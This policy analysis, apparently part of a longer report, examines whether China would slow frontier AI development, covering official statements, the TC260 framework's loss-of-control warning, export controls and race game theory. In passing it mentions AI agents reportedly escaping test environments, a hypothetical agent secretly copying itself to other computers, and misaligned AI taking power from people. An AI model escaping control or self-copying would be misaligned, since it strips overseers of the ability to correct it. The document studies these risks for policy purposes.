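Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a CAC magazine on 13 September, the day before Guo's reply. A minister's signed essay is better evidence of domestic policy than a spokesperson's answer to a foreign journalist. But Chen runs an intelligence service, so he emphasises enemies and secrets.

Chen lists six risks, which the financial site 金融界 summarised in Chinese:

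1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI can find software flaws quickly and link them into complete attacks. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies can use AI to collect data, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
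4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export restrictions and closed models to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned training data can worsen bias, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an automated decision.
6. **Warfare.** AI is becoming a central part of combat, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The list doesn't include AI that pursues its own goals or escapes human control. The fifth risk comes closest, but it concerns errors and responsibility in ordinary automated systems.

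Chen's remedies don't include slower development either. He wanted stricter security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, and faster work on laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also asked for more research on AI chips and software. His essay calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", in the English translation in Cowhig's blog post *2026* (2026).

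Most of the six risks come at least partly from foreign governments or companies. If China slowed down alone, it would become more dependent on others and less able to defend itself, which would worsen several of these risks. An American slowdown would suit Chen better, because it would delay hacking tools like the two he names. His essay therefore gives Beijing a reason to welcome American restraint but hardly any reason to slow its own AI development.

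### The regulators' warning about self-improving AI

Regulators said more about loss of control. On 1 September, before Amodei's proposal, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, presented five AI risks at a press conference. 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that the second was "extreme loss of control" (极端失控), which Wang linked to leaps in what models can do. The other four were unreliable technology, fast-changing applications, misuse that damages social order, and "technological hegemony".

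On 14 September, the same day as Guo's press conference, the CAC's standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, following versions in 2024 and 2025. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says research institutes and companies helped draft the new version under the CAC's guidance. Such a document takes far longer than two days to write, so version 3.0 can't have been a response to Amodei. The framework, like TC260's other guides, is not binding.

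National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with the change from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. It warns that cyberattacks are becoming more automated and that dangers on computer networks are spreading to the physical world. It also warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. It says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency (自加速态势) of this kind, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI's development will exceed what people can foresee and control.

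The drafters treat the speed of progress as a possible danger, which is close to Amodei's concern. But in the preface they ask only for attention and vigilance, and in their principles they call innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务). One of the five principles includes preventing loss of control, and nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages cover managing the risks of AI agents.

Some foreign commentators have drawn a stronger conclusion from the warning than its drafters did. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the warning alongside recent incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments. She argues that the United States and China should slow the race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly.

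Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The drafters' preference for rules and technical safeguards fits that view. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that in 2026 regulators began to pay more attention to what AI does, after years of concentrating on the content it generates. But she doubts that either the Chinese or the American government is ready for a real loss of control.

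### The "intelligence explosion" essay in Qiushi

In mid-November 2026, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay about an "intelligence explosion". In English, this usually means AI improving itself faster and faster until people can no longer keep up. According to the essay, AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects American and Chinese reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

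Other readers were more cautious. Some Chinese readers understand the term 智能爆发 as an "intelligence burst", which could just mean rapid progress in AI. But the warning about human survival doesn't depend on that translation. The essay may also express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Even so, the Party's editors evidently think it is acceptable for officials to read that AI could cause human extinction.

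The essay does not call for a slowdown, although anyone who believes that AI could threaten human survival has an obvious reason to want one. The author may think that better safeguards would be enough. Recommending slower development in a Party journal would also be awkward while the party-state promotes AI throughout the economy. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen a few days later, so the editors may have wanted to show that China takes the danger seriously without committing the country to anything.

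### A direct question in December

In early December, Amodei said that the American AI industry should not pause alone. He would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", but thought the chances of one were "very low", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). On 8 December, a Bloomberg journalist asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, whether China would agree to a coordinated decision to slow down, which Reuters had not asked Guo.

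Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the ministry had "noted relevant remarks". She added that AI should benefit people and that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, 2026). She supported exchanges on AI safety at the UN and other multilateral bodies, leading to a global framework based on "broad-based consensus".

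This time the spokesperson, Mao, did avoid the question. Bloomberg asked for a yes or no, and she gave neither. But her tone was milder than Guo's, as she accused nobody of fear-mongering and accepted that AI could get out of control.

Mao's preference for the UN could be a polite way of refusing. A consensus among nearly 200 governments would take years, while a slowdown at the frontier would mainly need two of them to agree. Beijing also prefers the UN for many other subjects, so she may only have been repeating its usual position. Her answer would allow China to join talks about a slowdown later, but it doesn't show that China wants them.

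*中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), an article on the large Chinese financial website 东方财富网, put Bloomberg's question in its headline and printed Amodei's condition that a pause be global and verifiable. A possible pause is evidently not a forbidden subject in the Chinese press.

The next day, a journalist asked Mao about reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead over China. She replied much more sharply that nobody should "seek absolute advantage and technological monopoly" and that China would protect its right to development (Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026)). Like the contrast with Guo's reply in September, this suggests that the ministry objects more strongly to American dominance than to talk of AI safety. However, three short answers are not much evidence, and the question about the CIA was bound to get a harsher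 reply.

### Scientists, advisers and executives

Chinese scientists and company leaders can't commit the government to anything, but they have taken much clearer positions than officials have. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has argued for slowing down. A *People's Daily* commentator interviewed him about an open letter that called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, and he said it is "better to slow down a bit" than to seek quick success and risk irreversible harm. The state-run *China Daily* published excerpts in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*, noting that the views were not necessarily its own.

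Zeng distinguishes AGI, which he regards as a tool with broad uses, from superintelligence, which he thinks could develop goals and thoughts that people would not understand. He thinks current training methods, in which people reward the answers they prefer, would probably not keep superintelligence in line with human values. His caution is therefore compatible with China's plans to explore AGI, unless AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. He also thinks that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

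Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has supported a conditional halt. In a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, he and other scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on governments to be ready to stop the development of models that showed worrying abilities in tests.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, opposes a general slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes the discussion, which followed new essays by Amodei and Altman. Amodei had disclosed that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman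 said that OpenAI had also slowed down, "at a real competitive cost".

Gao has long linked AI to national power. In February 2025 he called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in the *People's Daily*, according to ChinaTalk. But in Hong Kong he made an exception for systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own goals, which he would restrict. If a self-improving model counts as such a system, Gao would restrict some of the AI that worries Amodei most.

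Another speaker, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to a few company chiefs deciding the pace. He wanted the pace to depend on evidence and market forces, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation. That comparison leaves some room for pauses, because aviation regulators ground aircraft they consider unsafe.

The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who was also one of Yao's co-authors on the *Science* article, warned that the companies with the leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. If he is right, both proposals have a problem, because a rule that applies only to dangerous systems may take effect too late. His warning supports stopping before a danger is obvious, but he apparently didn't ask for a pause in Hong Kong.

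Chinese executives seem less worried. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Chinese AI developers may still need to make progress, according to Thorbecke. Huawei sells chips to those developers, so it would lose business if they slowed down. Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would help explain why they see self-improvement as a way to save researchers' time, while the CAC's experts treat it as a possible loss of control.

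### Political stability and loss of control

The table shows which of four risks officials mentioned in the main statements from September to December 2026. For the framework, it covers only the preface. It leaves out Guo's replies because he named no danger from AI itself.

| Statement | Political stability | Cyberattacks | Foreign dominance | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Lihong, CAC, 1 September | Partly, as harm to social order | No | Yes | Yes |
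| Chen Yixin, state security, 13 September | Yes, listed first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framework 3.0, TC260, 14 September | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mao Ning, foreign ministry, 8 December | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mao Ning, foreign ministry, 9 December | No | No | Yes | No |

Officials named foreign dominance and loss of control most often, three times each. This small sample probably exaggerates their concern about loss of control, because two of the statements were about AI safety and a third answered a question about a slowdown. The Chinese word 失控 can mean that an AI system no longer obeys people, or just that the use of a technology has got out of hand, and Mao may have meant either.

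China's binding rules have so far required companies to do much more about political content than about AI escaping human control. The chatbot standard has no test for that risk.

These concerns are different, and a system can raise one without the other. A chatbot that can only write would threaten political stability if it helped people organise a protest, even though it remained completely under its users' control. An agent that gives perfectly orthodox answers about the Party would pass a political test, but if it secretly copied itself onto other computers, its developer would have lost control of it.

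Beijing's concern for political stability gives it little reason to slow frontier AI development. The danger to stability comes mainly from what people do with AI, so the government can respond by filtering answers, punishing users and delaying the launch of a service, as it did with Baidu's chatbot in 2023. A more capable model is acceptable if it obeys the rules, and it might help the authorities find forbidden content. China can enforce these controls without an agreement with the United States.

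Loss of control is a stronger reason for a slowdown, because the danger comes from the system's own abilities, which may grow faster than anyone's methods for testing and restraining it. Filters on political answers would not help, and neither would strict Chinese rules if an American laboratory built the system. Beijing would then have an interest in how fast foreign companies advance and in ways to check what they are doing.

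An official who fears loss of control may still prefer better safeguards to slower progress. Ding's comparison with brakes and the framework's principles both suggest this preference. Such an official might even want China to advance faster, to understand the most dangerous systems or defend against those built abroad. The official would support a slowdown only if they also believed that safeguards can't keep up and that other countries will slow down too, and no Chinese official has publicly said both.

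The two concerns could also reinforce each other. An AI system that no longer obeyed people would not obey the Party either, and Chinese leaders have long acted against anything powerful that they can't direct. If they came to see advanced AI as a rival to the Party's authority, they might restrict it much more quickly than their statements on AI safety suggest.

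## What would a state-led push for frontier models look like?

The party-state already has most of the powers it would need to take charge of frontier AI development. It could provide money and restrict publication within weeks. Gathering enough chips would probably take a year or more, and would leave companies and their customers with less computing power. As of December 2026, analysts had found no state-led project of this kind. Beijing tightened its control over models, researchers and start-ups during the year, but mostly to stop them from leaving the country.

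### The orders Beijing could give

A government can centralise AI development without nationalising any laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how an American president might try this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of scarce goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government took almost all the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Chinese leaders could do much the same, with less risk that a court or parliament would stop them.

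Officials could most easily redirect the chips Huawei hasn't delivered yet by telling it to supply one or two chosen laboratories first. Those chips would start to arrive within months. Officials could also give orders to the state-owned telecom companies and local computing centres, which own many of the chips already in use.

Private companies' chips are harder to take. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, but only after the standing committee of the national parliament has decided on a mobilisation. A mobilisation would alarm investors and foreign governments, and open seizures would undermine the private sector promotion law of April 2025, in which the government promised businesses stronger protection. Officials would therefore be more likely to use informal pressure. Chinese companies depend on officials for licences,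 credit and clear rules, according to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, and a company that misjudges the politics can face financial ruin.

A large training run needs its chips on one fast network. Moving chips to a single site and connecting them might take six months to a year if a suitable building with enough power already existed. A new site would take longer, and Huawei's next building at Horinger isn't due to open until early 2028. Local officials would also have reasons to delay the move. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, so giving up a city's computing centre would weaken its mayor's record.

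Chinese laboratories still do most of their frontier training on foreign-owned chips abroad, over which Beijing has much less power than over chips in China. A secret national project could hardly use rented servers in Malaysia, so it would start with worse hardware than the laboratories use now.

Funding would be the simplest part of a state-led push. State banks could lend within weeks, and state funds already own shares in Zhipu and DeepSeek. A new national fund might take several months to set up. But more money would not immediately increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and companies don't always welcome the state as a shareholder. Graylin found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because it can count against them in foreign markets.

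The state could reassign researchers at its own universities and institutes within a few months. It has no ordinary peacetime power to conscript a private company's engineers, but it could press the company to lend them or contract the company to do the work. Taking the best people from several companies would stop much of those companies' work. The new team would also need time to learn to work together, and engineers who disliked secrecy might try to leave the country.

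The state could restrict publication quickly, because officials can classify research under the state secrets law and refuse to let a company export an unreleased model. They can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Under these restrictions, the laboratories would lose foreign users, whose demand now drives much of their revenue growth, and would learn less from each other unless the project gave them a private way to share results.

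Secured sites would probably take one to two years to build, or less if the army had suitable buildings. They would mainly protect model weights from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American research institute RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their weights. But secrecy would slow daily work because researchers might lose access to foreign software and colleagues elsewhere.

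### The whole-nation system and its precedents

The "whole-nation system" (举国体制) means concentrating China's money, people and institutions on a goal its leaders have chosen. Officials also use the term for the country's Olympic sports programme. In September 2022 a Party commission chaired by Xi adopted guidelines for a "new" version, meant to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies within a market economy.

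Under the new system, as the Jamestown Foundation describes it, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. This is much looser than a single national project, because the companies still choose most of their own research, compete for staff and customers, and decide which models to train.

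The most famous precedent is the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite. In January 1955 Mao's government decided to build a bomb. The Soviet Union trained Chinese scientists and supplied equipment, but withdrew its experts in 1960. In 1962 the Party set up a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai that could give orders to ministries, factories and the army. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb only 32 months later. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked on the programme under a false name for 17 years.

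The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that China's first atomic bomb cost about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, roughly the country's entire defence spending for 1957 and 1958. Two years of the official defence budget now comes to about $500 billion. China was paying for the bomb during a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Although the leaders gave scientists some protection, a mob beat the missile scientist Yao Tongbin to death in 1968, during the Cultural Revolution.

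The national semiconductor funds, which began in 2014, are a closer parallel to the AI industry. The state invested in companies, expecting a return, and the companies kept their own managers.

| | Nuclear and satellite programme | Semiconductor funds |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1955 to 1970 | Since 2014 |
| Cost | About two years of defence spending for the first bomb alone | About 690 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) in three rounds |
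| Achieved | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 | Growth of the chip manufacturer SMIC, Chinese memory makers and toolmakers |
| Failed to do | Create competitive civilian electronics or aircraft industries | Match the best foreign chips, or meet the goal of 70% self-sufficiency by 2025 |
| Other losses | Persecution of scientists, and resources diverted during a famine | Corruption cases against fund managers in 2022 and the failure of some large chip ventures |

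When China set out to build an atomic bomb, the United States had already shown in 1945 that it was possible, much of the physics was public, and a test would clearly succeed or fail. China also needed only a few bombs, at almost any price. Chip factories have to make millions of nearly perfect products cheaply. The chip funds' target was also known, but it moved every year as the best foreign factories improved, and officials could not eliminate manufacturing defects by decree.

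Matching an existing American model is a known target, as the atomic bomb was for China. Chinese laboratories know that such a model is possible, can read about many of the methods, and can compare their results on the same tests. A state project with enough chips could help them match it. But building a model better than any other is open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which methods will work. A government that puts most of its chips into one plan may choose the wrong one. Japan's government made that mistake in 1982 with its "Fifth Generation" computer project, which spent a decade on logic programming while the rest of the field moved on. China's many competing laboratories waste chips by duplicating work, but they also try more ideas.

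### Travel limits and the Manus order

Travel controls on people in AI grew stricter in stages. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By May 2026, important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people to the list.

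These reports rely on anonymous sources, but Beijing has also published a related rule. Since 15 September 2026, the authorities have been able to stop people suspected of breaking export or technology sales rules from leaving China, if the breach could endanger the country's industries or technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes alarm among ordinary citizens and foreign businesses.

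Bloomberg's sources linked the officials' fears to Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its founders had moved the company from China to Singapore, and Meta, the American owner of Facebook, completed a deal to buy it for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026, and the NDRC prohibited the purchase on 27 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

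The NDRC's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which suggests that regulators were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than its legal structure. On this reading, a start-up can't escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters if its founders, core technology or research facilities still have links to the mainland. Analysts quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) thought the order could set a precedent.

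Afterwards, Manus looked nothing like a national project. By October it had raised more than $500 million, was reopening its Beijing office and was hiring heavily, according to Peng. It planned to concentrate on personal assistants. Beijing had kept the company from coming under American control but apparently hadn't told it to work on anything else.

### The draft export controls

In June 2026 Chinese officials began private talks with AI companies about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry also discussed limits on sending important training data abroad and on letting foreigners download weights. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the ministry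 wanted to keep technology and leading start-ups from Western buyers, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

The laboratories' leaders told Graylin in July that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. He thought the leaders might not know about the plan, officials might disagree among themselves, or the planned limits might be narrow. The draft that followed fits the last explanation best.

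On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The catalogue has two parts, as CSET explains. One lists technologies that nobody may export at all, and a much longer one lists those whose export is restricted. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, describes what would go into each:

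- The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for settings such as national defence and critical infrastructure.
- The restrictions would cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. But K3's weights have been public since July, and the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source releases. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, according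 to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

MiniMax released M4, which is also above the limit, in December without its weights. This one delay is weak evidence about the licensing system, since MiniMax may have had commercial reasons. But if several companies keep the weights of large new models private or release them only after long delays, the system is probably stricter in practice than the ministry said.

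The draft would also give Beijing more oversight of offshore computing. It covers deploying models on servers abroad if they contain restricted technology, and exporters already have to register certain transfers. A laboratory that trains a model in Malaysia has to send code and data there, so the rules could cover some of its training. The ministry promised simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. This may not help companies that rent from foreign providers, but it suggests that officials do not want to stop offshore training.

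### A push or protection of assets?

The 2026 measures mostly protect what China already has. None of them gives a laboratory more chips, sets it a research goal or makes it share its methods with a competitor. The same draft covers solar panel manufacturing and gene therapy, so a technology's inclusion does not by itself suggest a secret race to develop it. The July 2025 revision of the catalogue added battery technologies, which CSET saw as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in them. The commerce ministry calls such revisions routine and says the 2026 draft does not target any particular country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

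However, a government planning a push would want many of the same controls. It would need to identify the best researchers and stop them from leaving. It would also need to know which laboratories have unreleased models, and the July talks reportedly covered such models. The controls therefore make a later push easier, but they don't show that Beijing has decided on one. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, describes the export draft similarly, as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now.

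The proposed ban shows that officials expect there to be models trained on sensitive national data and agents for defence work. These need not be frontier models. A government office could train a small model on secret files, or adapt an open-weight model that anyone can download.

### What might trigger a push?

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), already uses language models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year in which parts of the PLA mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could carry out support tasks by itself. These uses of existing models are consistent with a military that wants to adopt AI quickly but doesn't yet need its own frontier model.

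Known military spending on AI is also small compared with spending by frontier laboratories. A 2021 CSET study of 343 Chinese military contracts related to AI estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Anthropic spent about six times that amount on computing in three months of 2026. The CSET estimate is old, and the PLA doesn't publish its most secret contracts, so actual spending may now be much higher.

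The defence ministry's public statements don't call for a push either. In March 2026 a journalist asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US military had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran and wanted American companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. Jiang said that people must keep control of all weapons that use AI, and opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" (Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)). A spokesperson is unlikely to announce a secret programme, so the answer is poor evidence of what the PLA is building, but it does show that the ministry is watching how the United States uses AI in war.

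Hacking is a more likely trigger, because a frontier model can give its owner an advantage in hacking without any new weapons or factories. The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model have worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne. If Chinese officials found that American agencies were using such a model to break into important Chinese networks, they would have a strong reason to give a domestic laboratory whatever it needed. They could also start with a narrower project, since a model for finding software flaws doesn't have to be the best at other tasks.

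Earlier shocks from the United States have led to large Chinese technology programmes. The Ideas Letter argues that the 1991 Gulf War, the capture of an American spy plane in 2001 and Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance sped up China's push for technological independence, including its satellite navigation system, BeiDou. BeiDou took until 2020 to cover the whole world.

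ChatGPT was a shock of this kind, and Chinese leaders responded by changing which agency coordinated AI policy and supporting many companies rather than creating a single national project. A bigger American advance, such as AI that did most AI research by itself, might persuade them that gradual support was too slow. But if they waited until then to start a push that needs a year to gather its chips, they would be starting when the American lead was growing fastest. Leaders who worry about this have a reason to prepare early, and some of the 2026 controls may be such preparation.

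### Could outsiders detect a secret programme?

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that there had been "no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type Project for AGI", meaning a programme like the American one that built the first atomic bomb. ChinaTalk had reached the same conclusion earlier that year. Nothing in the public record of 2026 contradicts them. But these analysts worked mainly from public documents, budgets and companies' behaviour, which reveal less about a project the state wants to hide.

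Outsiders can see some parts of a state program and miss others, as American intelligence did with China's first nuclear bomb. In August 1964 analysts concluded from satellite photographs that Lop Nur, in the western desert, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But they expected the test after the end of the year because they thought China lacked the nuclear material. China exploded its bomb on 16 October. The analysts had underestimated a uranium plant whose output they couldn't photograph.

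A very large AI project would be easy to notice. A site with several hundred thousand Ascend chips would need hundreds of megawatts of power, new electrical equipment and a lot of cooling. Analysts measured Horinger's cooling from satellite images, and they could do the same elsewhere. Such a project would also use much of a year's production, so Huawei's other customers would complain about missing deliveries.

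A smaller project could hide in an ordinary data centre. Horinger already has enough chips to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models in a few months. The building would look the same from above whether Huawei was serving shoppers or training a secret model. Splitting the chips among several sites would make them harder to find but would slow down training.

People may be easier to track than computers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If well-known researchers from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all stopped publishing and attending conferences, foreign colleagues would notice within months. The travel limits weaken this signal because researchers now have another reason to miss foreign conferences. Stricter limits on publication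 would weaken it further, since a company protecting its methods and a team working for the state would both stop publishing.

Outsiders could therefore be fairly confident that China had no project on the scale of the largest American training runs, but much less confident that it had none using 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Foreign intelligence services may know more from intercepted messages or informants, but they seldom publish what they find.

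## Would China hold back if the United States did?

Nobody knows, because the US government has never offered to slow or stop frontier AI development. Nothing the Chinese government has published suggests it would stop just because American companies did. It might join a mutual slowdown, but probably only if it could check that the Americans were complying and the terms didn't keep China permanently behind. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to contact each other about incidents, but they did not agree to limit AI development.

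### The case against an American pause

Opponents of a pause argue that it would hand the lead to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but first set out the assumptions behind it. Applied to a pause, the argument has five steps:

1. AGI is possible soon. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026".
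2. Whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".
3. Chinese dominance would be a disaster for other countries. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first.
4. China would carry on while the United States paused. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".
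5. China could overtake the United States before the pause ended.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the second step the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI eventually takes over most AI research, so the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, and even a small lead keeps growing. That country then uses its AI to design weapons and defences so good that it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

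This reasoning has influenced American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

The fifth step is doubtful if the pause is short. In late November 2026 the best Chinese models may have been nine months behind American ones. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept improving as fast as the Americans had been, the Chinese companies would catch up in about nine months. A six-week pause, like the delay Anthropic has announced, would use up about a sixth of that lead. Aschenbrenner himself thought the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safer. A pause of several years, however, would give China time to catch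 up and move ahead.

### Is Beijing racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes the fourth step. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes in a race. The paper adds that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race.

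Official Chinese plans and spending mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. But since he wrote, Beijing's travel limits and draft export controls have weakened his point about secrecy. His evidence also describes how China behaves while it is behind. China might start racing for first place if the United States stopped and the lead came within reach.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that American racing will persuade Beijing to race too. This is plausible, because Chinese leaders have often responded to American advances with new technology programmes. This suggests that American restraint would make a push by Beijing less likely, but not that it would slow the Chinese companies already building frontier models.

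Chinese AI companies partly follow American releases. OpenAI introduced a model trained to reason at length before answering in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way, four months later. Anthropic's Mythos led Chinese companies to attempt their own versions. If American releases stopped, Chinese companies would probably slow down once they had caught up. They would be unlikely to stop, because they have their own researchers and investors and say they want AGI.

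### Is racing worth it for the winner?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is a bad idea even for the country most likely to win. They count five kinds of catastrophe that fast, careless development makes more likely:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power from people.
- A small group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country that fears losing the race starts a war to prevent it.
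- Rapid changes pile up until important institutions collapse.
- People gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any single takeover.

A country can dominate others through AI only if it controls the AI. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader's advantage would grow, but so would the risk that nobody controlled the result. This is a good reply to the dominance doctrine, which assumes the same rapid self-improvement. The argument is less persuasive to people who expect to solve the control problem in time. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing development would slow safety research too.

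In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the related idea that countries should give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that this makes sense only if technological leads last, rules seriously slow companies down, and the extra speed makes a country safer. Against the first assumption, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

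That evidence is weaker now, because the gap widened again in the autumn of 2026. If imitation erases a lead within months, a country gains little by racing, but it would also lose its lead quickly if it paused.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety measures would slow the United States too little to decide the race. This is a reasonable defence of testing and security rules, but it doesn't help the case for a pause, which would slow the country far more.

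### A two-player example

Game theory can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 each | United States 0, China 3 or 5 |
| United States races | United States 3 or 5, China 0 | 2 each |

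Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and each does worst if it holds back alone. The payoff from racing alone is uncertain. It is 5 for a government that expects lasting dominance and 3 for one that fears losing control of what it builds.

Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average. If racing alone is worth 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is more than two thirds. At an 80% chance, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5.

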